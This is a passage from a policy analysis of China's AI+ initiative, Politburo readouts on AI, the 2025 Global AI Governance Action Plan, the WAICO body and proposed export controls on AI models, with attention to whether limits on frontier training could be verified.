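| Measure | Latest figure | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI penetration in "key industries" | Over 80% | NDRC, reported December 2026 |
| Larger manufacturers using AI | Over 30% | Industry ministry, December 2026 |
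| People using generative AI | Over 700 million, or over 50% | CNNIC, for June 2026 |

The NDRC gives its 80 per cent figure without listing the industries or defining penetration. *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (Global Times, 2026) reports the industry ministry's figure, which covers only manufacturers above a size threshold, so the share among all manufacturers is probably lower. Both figures could still be correct. If the NDRC counts an industry as penetrated once some of its firms use AI, nearly every industry could qualify while most firms still did not use it.

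The manufacturing figure is also of little use for measuring speed. People's Daily's *Generative AI Users in China Exceed 700 Million as of the First Half of This Year* (2026) already gave it as over 30 per cent for June, so the rounding hides any rise since then. According to CNNIC, computing capacity grew 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, reaching 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second).

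The figure of 700 million users is an estimate, as Wang notes, and is about half of China's population, children included. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of users ask AI questions. People's Daily adds that 47.8 per cent use it for images or video, 37.6 per cent for text, and 32.5 per cent for work summaries, minutes or slides. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, and these percentages don't measure how often people use AI or how much time it saves them.

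It remains unclear whether China is on course for 70 per cent in 2027. It has passed that level when measured by industry, but is well short when measured by person or by manufacturer. A count of devices would also be rising fast, since companies shipped more than 100 million AI-enabled phones, computers and other smart devices in the first half of 2026.

### Whether AI has raised productivity

There is much less evidence on productivity, and most of it comes from individual plants. The steelmaker Baowu uses an AI controller to manage its furnaces, from mixing materials to removing slag. Science and Technology Daily reports that this brings in tens of millions of yuan a year, a small gain for the world's largest steel producer.

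People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) describes a larger change at an asphalt plant run by Shandong Chambroad Petrochemicals. Operators there used to watch the controls for long periods and adjust them whenever the raw materials changed. An AI model now sets the controls, and it can also predict changes in key indicators and respond to abnormal conditions by adjusting operations. Manual operations in the control room have fallen by more than 80 per cent, and work on the factory floor by more than a third.

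These are before-and-after claims about showcase plants, with no comparison group. A plant may have bought new machinery at the same time as the AI system, and well-run firms may adopt AI sooner and also perform better for other reasons. A more convincing study would follow similar plants with and without AI for several years and compare how much each produced from its labour and capital. Even then, good results in a hundred plants might not show up in national figures if most firms hadn't adopted AI.

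Arcesati suggests output per worker in each industry as a better test of AI+ than the number of robots. This test is useful but imperfect, because output per worker also rises when a firm simply buys more equipment. The Party's own measure, total factor productivity, is meant to correct for that.

Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that AI's contribution to growth would depend in the short term on investment in computing infrastructure (*Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). Much of that contribution may therefore come from construction for now, which is the kind of capital-driven growth that new quality productive forces are supposed to replace. The forecast that China's AI-related sectors will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030 has a similar weakness, because it measures the size of those sectors and not AI's effect on the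 rest of the economy.

### The sceptics and the official reply

Arcesati thinks the leadership treats AI as a cure for too many problems, from an ageing population to climate change. She also sees cash-strapped local governments joining in while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. Humanoid robot makers already have the same difficulty. The industry ministry counts more than 400 models of humanoid robot, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) reports that heavy research spending kept their makers from becoming profitable despite rising sales.

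In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen explains that when Beijing turns a technology into a national campaign, officials and companies mobilise on a scale that can lead to reckless investment. He thinks humanoid robots could follow electric cars and solar panels into falling prices, excess capacity and trade disputes. The correction usually comes as a political signal from the top, and outsiders find its timing hard to predict.

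The policy is harder to defend for robots than for solar panels and electric cars, where China came to dominate the world market despite all that waste. A factory can use a cheap solar panel immediately, but a cheap robot is of little use until it can do the job. Chen says that robot hands still lack human dexterity and that models trained on text are poorly suited to judging distance and movement on a production line.

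The government accepts much of the complaint about duplication. The NDRC has criticised regions for choosing the same industries, and state media now carry warnings against projects launched mainly to follow a trend. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first because their gains are easy to measure. He wants schools, hospitals and public administration to move more slowly. This advice is sensible, but mayors with targets to meet and funds to spend may not follow it.

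Much AI use is also shallow. Zhu says that in the earlier phase many applications never got beyond sample projects. According to Yang, the main obstacles in manufacturing are the need for very reliable systems and good data, the wide differences between factories, and the high cost of adapting AI to each one, rather than the limits of large models. If he is right, a slightly better model would help the average factory less than cleaner data and cheaper installation, which fits the official emphasis on pilot bases and datasets.

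Shallow use of AI in 2026 does not by itself mean the initiative is failing, since factory owners also took a long time to reorganise around the electric motor. It would be more worrying if firms were still using AI mainly for meeting minutes and slides in 2030, when, under the Opinions, the intelligent economy is meant to be a major source of growth.

The official reply is weakest on jobs. Chen found little from officials or in policy documents about workers whom AI might displace. He gives two reasons. Chinese political culture has long treated technology as progress, so officials look first at the new industries it creates. And many workers in the richest cities are migrants without local household registration, for whom local officials have little formal responsibility. He doesn't expect the shrinking workforce to solve the problem, because AI is more likely to disrupt office work than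 carpentry or building maintenance, and many young graduates are already unemployed.

The Opinions ask officials to assess risks to employment, steer innovation towards areas that create jobs and support training. They also direct AI towards dangerous work and jobs that employers struggle to fill, and the NDRC has since prioritised mining, work at height and disaster response. But the Opinions set no limit on job losses and promise no compensation.

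Zhu Songchun, an AI scientist and a member of China's top political advisory body, defends the policy by saying that industrial AI frees people from repetitive work for tasks that need judgement, rather than replacing them. That may be true at the asphalt plant, but a factory that cuts its on-site work by a third must either give its staff other work or employ fewer of them. People's Daily Online gives no staffing figures. Chen says that nobody yet has credible estimates of how many jobs AI will create and destroy, in China or anywhere else.

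## What the Politburo has said about AI

The Politburo spent an afternoon studying AI four months before the State Council issued the AI+ Opinions. State media published a short summary, which specialists interpreted very differently. Some concluded that the government expects to win by using AI everywhere, while one concluded that it was alarmed by the prospect of American supremacy.

### How a study session works

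In a collective study session, Politburo members hear a lecture on a single subject, discuss it and then listen to a speech by Xi. Under Xi they have held one roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after an ordinary Politburo meeting, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). A professor often gives the lecture, but an official or an officer usually does when the subject is Party discipline or the armed forces. Some sessions have no lecturer, such as the one in January 2024 at which Xi defined new quality productive forces. The members had read up on the subject themselves, and several spoke.

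In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the Politburo's 2025 session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute stresses that such sessions serve as signals to industry and the bureaucracy. In April 2025, for example, Xi called for government procurement to support AI, and the AI+ Opinions repeated the call in August.

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, in 2018 and 2025. These show that the leaders think AI is important, but not that it outranks everything else. People's Daily's list of sessions from October 2022 to April 2026 also includes ones on World Trade Organization rules, religion, disaster relief and the history of governing China's borderlands.

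### The 2018 and 2025 readouts compared

| Theme | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | New sources of growth for a slowing economy; higher total factor productivity | Better traditional industries; openings for emerging and future ones |
| Applications | Industry, schools, medicine, elder care, city management, public security | In the headline; mainly industry and science |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies in Chinese hands; chips not mentioned | High-end chips and basic software, in a system that China controls |
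| Risk | A few sentences in a passage on people's livelihoods | A separate paragraph, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| International cooperation | Nothing | A separate paragraph on developing countries and common rules |

The 2018 readout contains a fuller economic case for AI than the 2025 readout, and better quotations for showing that Beijing sees AI as an engine of growth. In DigiChina's translation, Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China was moving from high-speed to high-quality development and urgently needed innovations such as AI to "add wealth and enhance strength". He wanted AI to raise total factor productivity. The 2025 readout mentions neither productivity nor "new quality productive forces", a phrase Xi had by then been promoting for more than a year and a half. Perhaps the Politburo no longer needed to be persuaded of AI's economic value.

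Applications moved into the headline in 2025, but their range narrowed. Xi's long list of social uses from 2018, from housing and transport to care for disabled people, is gone. The remaining uses are mostly upgrading industry and speeding up research, with help from tax policy, procurement and education. The AI+ Opinions brought many of the social uses back.

The 2025 text is much more specific about self-reliance. In 2018 Xi said that China must hold the core technologies itself, but in 2025, after more than two years of American and allied controls on semiconductors, he named high-end chips and foundational software. He also admitted to remaining shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies. CSET's translation lacks that sentence, but it appears in the translation in Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, and in the Chinese text printed alongside. Without it, readers can't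 tell which gaps Xi means in his next remark, about facing up to China's gaps.

Xi also called both the opportunities and the risks of AI "unprecedented", though the Chinese uses slightly different words for each, roughly "never before had" for the opportunities and "never before met" for the risks. The goal of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" had already appeared in the 2018 readout, where DigiChina translated the first word as "secure", since the Chinese word can mean either.

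### "Win superiority"

In the sentence of the 2025 readout that matters most for arms control, Xi spoke of what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", in CSET's translation. Sinocism translates this as "gain the advantage", which is milder and probably closer to the Chinese. The Chinese noun, *youshi*, also occurs earlier in the readout, in a phrase about the strengths of China's political system, where CSET translates it as "advantages". So Xi was certainly talking about competition, but *youshi* doesn't imply domination.

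Xi had also raised competition in 2018, when he described AI as a way to gain the initiative in global science and technology and wanted Chinese theorists in the front ranks.

Xi's sentence makes gaining the advantage conditional on breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and this condition is more revealing than the noun. He then turned to basic research, chips and software, and to using AI to change how scientists work, before discussing factories, markets and data in the next paragraph. In the speech, Xi strongly emphasised applications and expressed an ambition to win, but he did not name applications as the way to win. Someone who read only the headline would expect China to compete by using AI, and would miss the role Xi gave to research.

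### Is adoption the way to win?

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argues that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption, without racing towards AGI. Loke bases this on the instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and links it to a principle Xi introduced in 2020, that economic transformation and value creation should guide the country's scientific priorities.

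Loke also relies on what the government did after ChatGPT's release. It worked on market reforms and wider access to computing power and data, and did not put its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. This is better evidence than the slogan because the government had to give something up. A state that believed in a race to AGI would have been tempted to give its scarce chips to whichever lab was ahead.

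The sentence about winning counts against Loke's view, since it puts research first. Xi's call to use the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", which other translators call the whole-of-nation system, is weaker evidence against it. Loke takes the phrase to mean that the government organises and funds while the market delivers the breakthroughs. That may well be how the system works for AI, but Beijing used an earlier version to build its atomic bomb, so the phrase doesn't rule out a crash programme. The clearest evidence against Loke's view would be a decision to reserve most of the country's best chips for one or two very large training projects. One domestic cluster of 100,000 chips, which may only be running existing models, isn't enough to show this.

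Triolo starts from a different sentence, the one about concentrating efforts on "high-end microchips and foundational software". He sees it as a direct response to what the leadership probably regards as an existential threat. He says Chinese leaders increasingly believe that the United States intends to reach AGI first, gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against China. He concludes that it is "game on for AI supremacy".

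If Triolo is right, Beijing has a strong reason to want proof that American laboratories are complying with any limit on training. But the sentence on chips doesn't by itself show that he is right, since a government that cared only about diffusion would also want a secure supply of chips. Xi was asking for Chinese control of core technologies in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The 2025 readout doesn't mention AGI or the United States. Kevin Neville, another contributor to the forum, thinks that governments everywhere are trying to reduce their exposure to the same shocks, and that China's policy is less exceptional than it looks.

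Sinocism also finds a reply to Washington in the readout, but in the closing paragraph on international cooperation, which it reads as a clever answer to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. Triolo cites the same rule to explain the passage on chips. Both may be right about the motive, but a reply to export controls is not necessarily a reply to AGI. Triolo's claim would be more plausible if a Chinese leader named an American lead in AGI as the danger, and less plausible if Beijing kept pressing for chips while showing little interest in what American laboratories were training.

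### What silence about AGI means

Helen Toner, of CSET, found it striking that the readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She describes the lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, as an old-school machine-learning researcher who works on computer vision and pattern recognition, outside the areas that were booming in 2025. She infers that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newer developments, or at least that the leaders did not want to emphasise them to an outside audience.

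The 2018 readout gives this some support. It lists deep learning, human-machine cooperation and autonomous operation as features of the new AI, and names supercomputing and neuroscience among the fields behind the advance. Readouts can evidently include technical terms when the leadership wants them. AI changed far more between 2018 and 2025 than in the years before 2018, yet the 2025 readout was less technical.

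But an omission can also mean very little. On 7 December 2026 the Politburo met to discuss the economy in 2027. Xinhua's summary, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on 2027 economic work, Party conduct* (2026), describes a growing role for new quality productive forces in development but does not mention AI. That is weak evidence that the leadership had lost interest in AI since the October guidelines. Toner's inference is safer as a claim about what the leaders chose to emphasise than as a claim about what they had heard about. The full text of Zheng's lecture or Xi's speech could overturn it if either discusses AGI.

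Johanna Costigan, of the Paulson Institute, reads the same text as a sign that policymakers tacitly support AGI, as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Xi wanted AI to lead "a paradigm shift in scientific research", and foreign AI researchers have long used "paradigm shift" for leaps in what AI can do. Costigan found the phrase used in three senses in a March 2025 *People's Daily* article, including in a grand claim about redefining the boundaries of human wisdom. She rejects the assumption that the Party would suppress AGI for fear of losing control.

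This reading has less textual support than any other in the forum. Xi's sentence is about how scientists work, and Costigan notes that Chinese writers also use "paradigm shift" for upgrading old industries and even for administrative law, so the phrase is weak evidence about AGI. Her conclusion is still plausible on other grounds, because a government that wants AI to transform science would lose a lot by banning the most capable systems. That conclusion would prove false if regulators stopped a profitable and apparently safe project because its developers were aiming at AGI. Toner and Costigan could also both be right, since leaders may welcome whatever useful systems laboratories produce without planning around AGI.

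### How strong the warning was

The remaining disagreement is about the paragraph on risk. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, said the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" was Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date. He took the detailed instructions on monitoring, early warning and emergency response as a sign that regulation was imminent. He also traced the description of AI as a public good to international statements on AI safety, and inferred that Chinese advocates of safety, though still a minority, were gaining influence.

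Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, agreed that the wording was new. They said the leadership had never before described AI risks as unprecedented, and that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two. But they thought Xi was amplifying existing policy rather than changing it. Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 and an emergency plan revised in February 2025 already referred to similar mechanisms. Because standard-setting agencies had detailed work plans, Wagner and Zhou were unsure that a speech would speed them up.

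Their caution has proved mostly justified. The joint guidelines of October 2026 repeat Xi's call for such a system eighteen months after he made it, though ministries may have built parts of the system in the meantime.

The larger uncertainty is what Xi was warning about, since the readout describes no specific danger. Chinese rules at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while standards bodies and security experts increasingly discussed graver risks, including threats to human existence. Wagner and Zhou consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo discussed these graver risks too. If Xi meant systems that people might lose control of, his warning gives Beijing a reason to want limits on frontier training, but it gives no such reason if he meant mostly censorship and privacy. Concern about losing control would be unrelated to growth and would apply to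 American systems as much as to Chinese ones.

### Two meetings on 30 July 2026

The Politburo does not appear to have held another study session on AI since April 2025. The closest was a session on "future industries" on 30 January 2026, where Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave a lecture. AI has instead come up at meetings on other matters, including two on 30 July 2026.

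The first was a regular meeting on the economy. The Politburo set the date of the next Central Committee plenum and discussed how to raise domestic demand and speed up public spending in the second half of the year. In Xinhua's readout, AI takes up one line in a list, between support for basic research and breakthroughs in frontier technology. Officials are to advance the AI+ initiative, develop new forms of the "intelligent economy" and improve the governance of AI. The Politburo presented AI as one of several ways to modernise industry, with no suggestion of a race, and acknowledged that the economy faces difficulties.

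That afternoon the same people held a study session on modernising the armed forces. The lecturer was Sun Zheng, from the strategic planning office of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the military. According to Xinhua, Xi said that combat power is always the fundamental aim of military modernisation and the standard for judging it. He wanted the military to make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", use networked information systems better, and gradually build an "intelligent military system". The Chinese phrase for "unmanned technologies" more naturally suggests drones and other crewless machines than AI tools in general, which is how Varma (2026) reads it in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*.

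The session came just before Army Day on 1 August, and the Politburo had also studied military subjects in late July of 2023 and 2024, so the timing was not a sign of alarm. The session is useful because it contrasts with the morning's business. The leaders used the same Chinese word for an "intelligent" economy and an "intelligent" military system, but they judged the economy by growth and productivity and the armed forces by whether they can win.

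The Politburo's emphasis on the economy when it discusses AI depends partly on the occasion. The April 2025 readout, which was about AI itself, doesn't mention the armed forces, so a reader who relied on it could have wrongly concluded that the leadership saw no military use for the technology. This should make us more careful about drawing conclusions from the lack of references to AGI in the same document.

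The military session is weaker evidence against the idea that Beijing cares mainly about applications. Drones and battlefield networks are applications too, and an army can benefit from putting adequate AI in thousands of machines without having the world's best model. Nothing in the readout suggests that Xi expects a single powerful system to decide a war, and the word "gradually" suggests that he doesn't.

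Xi also told ministries and local governments to strongly support military modernisation, and asked for closer cooperation between military and civilian bodies. Local officials who promote AI in factories are therefore also expected to help the military, and some of the companies and data centres they support could serve both the economy and the army. Foreign inspectors would then be asking to enter buildings that matter to both, which Beijing would find much harder to allow.

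## The Global AI Governance Action Plan and AI as an international public good

The Politburo readout of April 2025 included a paragraph on helping developing countries and agreeing common rules for AI. Three months later, China's Foreign Ministry published a much fuller version, the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. If Beijing wanted other states to accept limits on frontier training and prove their compliance, the plan would be one of the first places to look for that request.

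The table groups the points by purpose and gives the approximate length of each group in the English text. Some points would fit in more than one group.

| Purpose | Points | Words | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing AI and using it in industry and public services | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 360 | 26% |
| Infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 420 | 29% |
| Technical standards | 8 | 110 | 8% |
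| Safety | 10 | 160 | 12% |
| UN institutions and international dialogue | 11, 13 | 240 | 17% |
| Capacity building in developing countries | 12 | 130 | 9% |

More than half of the Action Plan's text is about developing AI, supplying it with computing power and data, and getting people to use it. Only one of its 13 points is devoted to safety, but that point is the longest.

Much of the plan presents Chinese domestic policy to an international audience. Point 2 mentions "AI Plus", a month before the State Council issued the AI+ Opinions. Point 3 recommends AI for manufacturing, consumption, health care, education and farming, and under point 9, governments should lead by using it in their own services. In *A new paradigm*, a defence of the plan, Fudan University researcher Liu (2025) considers the plan's main contribution to be shifting the purpose of global AI governance from managing a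 technology to helping countries develop.

### What the plan's main phrases ask of other states

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can easily be excluded from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. A published AI model comes close because any number of people can download a copy. Private models don't qualify because their owners decide who may use them, and computing power doesn't because two people can't both have full use of the same chip.

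When the Global AI Governance Action Plan calls AI "an international public good", it sets out a goal for how states should treat AI more than it describes how AI works now. The phrase is a request for the leading countries to share data, software and methods, and point 2 asks everyone to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The plan doesn't name American export controls on chips, but they are presumably among those barriers.

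Under the principle of "respecting national sovereignty", states should let each other choose their own AI rules, including rules on political content. The principle excludes only checks that a state hasn't agreed to, because governments exercise their sovereignty when they sign a treaty that admits foreign inspectors.

"Capacity building" means helping poorer countries get the equipment, skills and institutions to develop and regulate AI themselves. This is the most specific of the three requests, and it is directed at the countries that lead in AI. Point 12 encourages them to help build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories, train people, create datasets and match buyers with suppliers. The Global AI Governance Action Plan asks very little of the receiving countries, but a country that gets its data centres, training and datasets from one supplier will probably find it expensive to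 switch.

### What points 10 and 12 would reveal about a model

Points 10 and 12 contain the provisions closest to verification. The plan leaves their details open, so the table shows what each could reveal if states carried it out seriously.

| Provision | What another state could learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk testing and evaluation (10) | How a tested model performed, if the results are shared | Anything about models that nobody submits |
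| Sharing information on risks and threats (10) | Accidents, attacks and newly found weaknesses | Incidents that a government or company keeps quiet |
| Traceability of AI services (10) | Which provider's system someone misused | What developers are training in private |
| Mutual recognition of safety assessments (12) | Which tests a product passed, and how the testers work | How much compute went into the model |

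Mutual recognition is an idea from trade. If two governments recognise each other's safety tests for electric kettles, a manufacturer can test a kettle once and sell it in both countries. Each government then checks foreign goods less, because it trusts the other's laboratories. The Action Plan probably means something similar for AI, since it lists mutual recognition under capacity building, next to training courses and trade events, rather than under safety.

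The two governments would still learn about each other's testing, since officials would want to know which tests the other country uses and who runs them before trusting its results, and they might repeat a few. But if both governments had also agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, the tests might not reveal a breach. If one company trained a model with half the permitted compute and another secretly used five times the limit, both models might pass the same tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and receive the same certificate. The second company could also submit a smaller model and hide the forbidden one.

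Good testing also requires more access than the plan provides for. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo explains that evaluators need copies of a model saved during training and data on its internal activity, as well as the finished product. He considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but finds little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release. A foreign government that recognised the laboratory's results might therefore be relying on whatever the companies chose to submit.

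Even so, Chinese specialists seem interested in common tests. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the 2026 conference, heard unprompted support there for an international standard on safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is best known for inspecting nuclear sites, but Graylin does not report support for inspecting data centres. Graylin also argues that a jointly recognised set of tests would improve on the status quo and give each side something new to check. That is reasonable for claims about what a released model can do, but the tests would help much less with a secret training run.

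### Why the plan has no limits on training

The 2025 plan contains no limit on training, no compute threshold and no provision for inspections. It assigns nobody to check whether states follow its recommendations. It mentions compute only as something to expand, share and make more efficient. The plan uses the word "thresholds" for obstacles to innovation that it aims to lower, and its "compliance system" is for open-source software.

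Point 4 proposes a unified standard for computing power, apparently so that different countries' systems can work together. The standard could incidentally help with a future limit, because governments would need an agreed unit of measurement before they could agree on a ceiling.

The plan probably omits a ceiling on training because of its audience, rather than because Beijing doesn't care what its rivals train. It is addressed to governments, companies, research institutes and private citizens everywhere, and most countries will never train a frontier model. A ceiling would bind a few companies in a few countries, whose governments would want to negotiate it among themselves. The plan is also only a proposal, so it gives an inspector little to verify. For example, it would be hard to show that a government had broken a promise to "explore" traceability.

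The plan was therefore likely to leave out limits on AI whatever Beijing thought. Suppose that a Chinese government worried about American AI training would leave them out 95 per cent of the time, and an indifferent one 99 per cent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before reading the plan should then put the chance of indifference at 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result will stay close to 50 per cent as long as both kinds of government would nearly always leave limits out.

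The White House published its own AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, three days before the Chinese one. The American plan calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also directs officials to assess what rivals' AI systems can do. The Chinese plan is friendlier to the United Nations and offers more to poor countries. Neither plan proposes an agreed limit on training or inspections of Chinese data centres. The American plan leaves these out even though it openly describes AI as a race, so their absence from the Chinese plan is poor evidence that Beijing isn't racing.

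The drafters of the 2025 plan may still have been indifferent to frontier models. They could have asked for something mild, such as advance notice of very large training runs. Diplomatic texts of this kind can also discuss frontier models. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the chair of the following year's conference called on countries to strengthen safeguards for them. So the type of document explains the lack of inspections better than it explains why the plan says nothing specific about the most capable models.

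### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the opening address to an audience from more than 100 countries. He presented the general-purpose view of AI, mentioning the steam engine, electricity and the internet, calling AI a new engine of world growth, and saying that all sectors and businesses should benefit from it (Xi 2026, *Full text*).

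Xi also wanted AI to be "always under human control" and asked for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. In January 2026, Xi had raised the danger for future technologies in general. Arcesati is still unsure whether China's leaders share the worries of foreign safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

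Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, links the change to the progress of Chinese companies. While their models lagged, the dangers of the most advanced systems seemed remote to Chinese officials, and rules on applications seemed enough. If Lu is right, Beijing's interest in frontier risks should grow as Chinese models improve.

Observers at the conference formed different impressions. In the account by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Graylin found that regulators still use "safety" mainly to mean information security and content control, and doubts they will be very receptive to proposals about loss of control. Both may be right, since regulators can take a long time to act on new language from top leaders.

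Xi asked for new laws and repeated his 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, most of which a government can organise at home. None of his remedies involved checking on another country. In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", probably a criticism of American export controls.

The 2025 plan describes AI itself as an international public good, whereas Xi said, in the official English text, that China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI". Xi's wording commits China to less, because China can choose which goods to provide. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If 100 countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year.

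The NDRC and other departments issued a more detailed cooperation plan the same day. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists its eight areas as data, computing power, ecosystems, industrial uses, talent, rules and standards, governance, and ethics. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) adds that the plan includes shared open-source communities and closer international cooperation under AI+. The NDRC, which coordinates AI+ at home, is therefore also promoting it abroad.

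### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The conference's main institutional result was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such a body a year earlier, according to the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and others signed soon after.

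SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any member of the European Union. In November, the Foreign Ministry gave the total as 38, according to Yicai.

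Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's tasks include matching supply with demand, building capacity, encouraging open-source software and coordinating rules and technical standards. A council of all members decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

Because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, Magliveras warns that WAICO could start out as little more than a bilateral arrangement. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua, and China was the first country to ratify it.

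Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding rules on AI, which the UN might then find hard to ignore. But WAICO is very unlikely to limit frontier training. Soon after the signing, the state broadcaster CCTV reported an assurance that joining would not place "unnecessary constraints and limits" on any country's AI development. Because this is an explicit promise to prospective members, it is much better evidence of what Beijing wants from WAICO than silence would be, but it reveals little about what Beijing might want from Washington. The United States isn't a member, so WAICO couldn't inspect American data centres even if its council wanted to.

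### Influence in the Global South

Critics see the talk of public goods as a way to gain customers and influence in the Global South. Kendra Schaefer, of Trivium China, argues in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She sees WAICO as another way to steer them towards that technology.

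SESEC, which follows Chinese standard-setting for European standards bodies, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Most members have limited technical capabilities, so they would struggle to write alternatives. Standards also affect trade. If a health ministry buys only software that passes a Chinese test, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there.

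The main reply is that these countries need AI and have few affordable sources of it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that most countries have no frontier laboratory, so an offer of protection from exclusion will appeal to them more than it does to Washington. The United States also wants other countries to buy complete AI systems from its companies.

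A country's dependence on China will vary with what it accepts. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. It will have much less freedom if it also relies on Chinese chips, cloud services and technicians.

Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's competitive intent, while those who see WAICO as a complement to the UN's work are right about its substance. That is sensible, because training and computing power are useful to a poor country whatever the donor's motives. The critics may also be overestimating WAICO, since Schaefer herself notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been especially successful.

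### Possible curbs on Chinese model exports

Shortly before Xi's speech, reports emerged that Beijing might restrict exports of China's best AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes talks between Chinese authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) interprets the reports as a sign that both China and the United States increasingly regard such models as strategic assets.

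Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models. Graylin suggests three explanations: the laboratories hadn't yet been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move away from open models.

The third explanation gained support on 16 October 2026, when the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), most AI technology would remain free to export. The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not technology that is already public, or foreign use of Chinese models through websites, apps and similar online services. The ministry took public comments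 until 15 November.

Under these rules, a hospital in Kenya could keep using a Chinese model that runs on the developer's own servers. But if the model contained restricted technology, the developer might need a licence to install it on the hospital's machines. The hospital would then get the service without the means to run it independently, which is close to the opposite of capacity building. The proposal does include simpler licensing for open-source exports, though, which could soften the effect. Point 5 of the 2025 plan had also left room for restrictions by supporting the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology.

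Writing in Graylin and colleagues before the October proposal, Loke argues that Beijing can remain committed to openness without publishing every model. In her view, that commitment also includes sharing the know-how and infrastructure that others need to build, own and deploy AI. Narrow controls might be compatible with this commitment, but broad controls on deployment abroad would not be.

In July, Arcesati couldn't tell whether the talk of restrictions came from fear of unsafe models or fear of losing know-how. The ministry has since given misuse as one reason, mentioning systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Fear of misuse would give Beijing a reason to care what its rivals are training. Protecting know-how would make sense even if AI were only a useful technology like electricity. The final list may help to separate the two motives. Controls limited to dangerous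 abilities would suggest concern about misuse, while controls on training methods and computing clusters would suggest that Beijing was also protecting its position in the competition with the United States.

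## Does the focus on applications show that Beijing discounts AGI?

China's AI programmes focus on applications in factories, hospitals and robotics, and rarely mention AGI. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts long insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, uses that slang for the belief that AI will probably surpass people at essentially all mental work within years rather than decades, and that this justifies enormous investment now.

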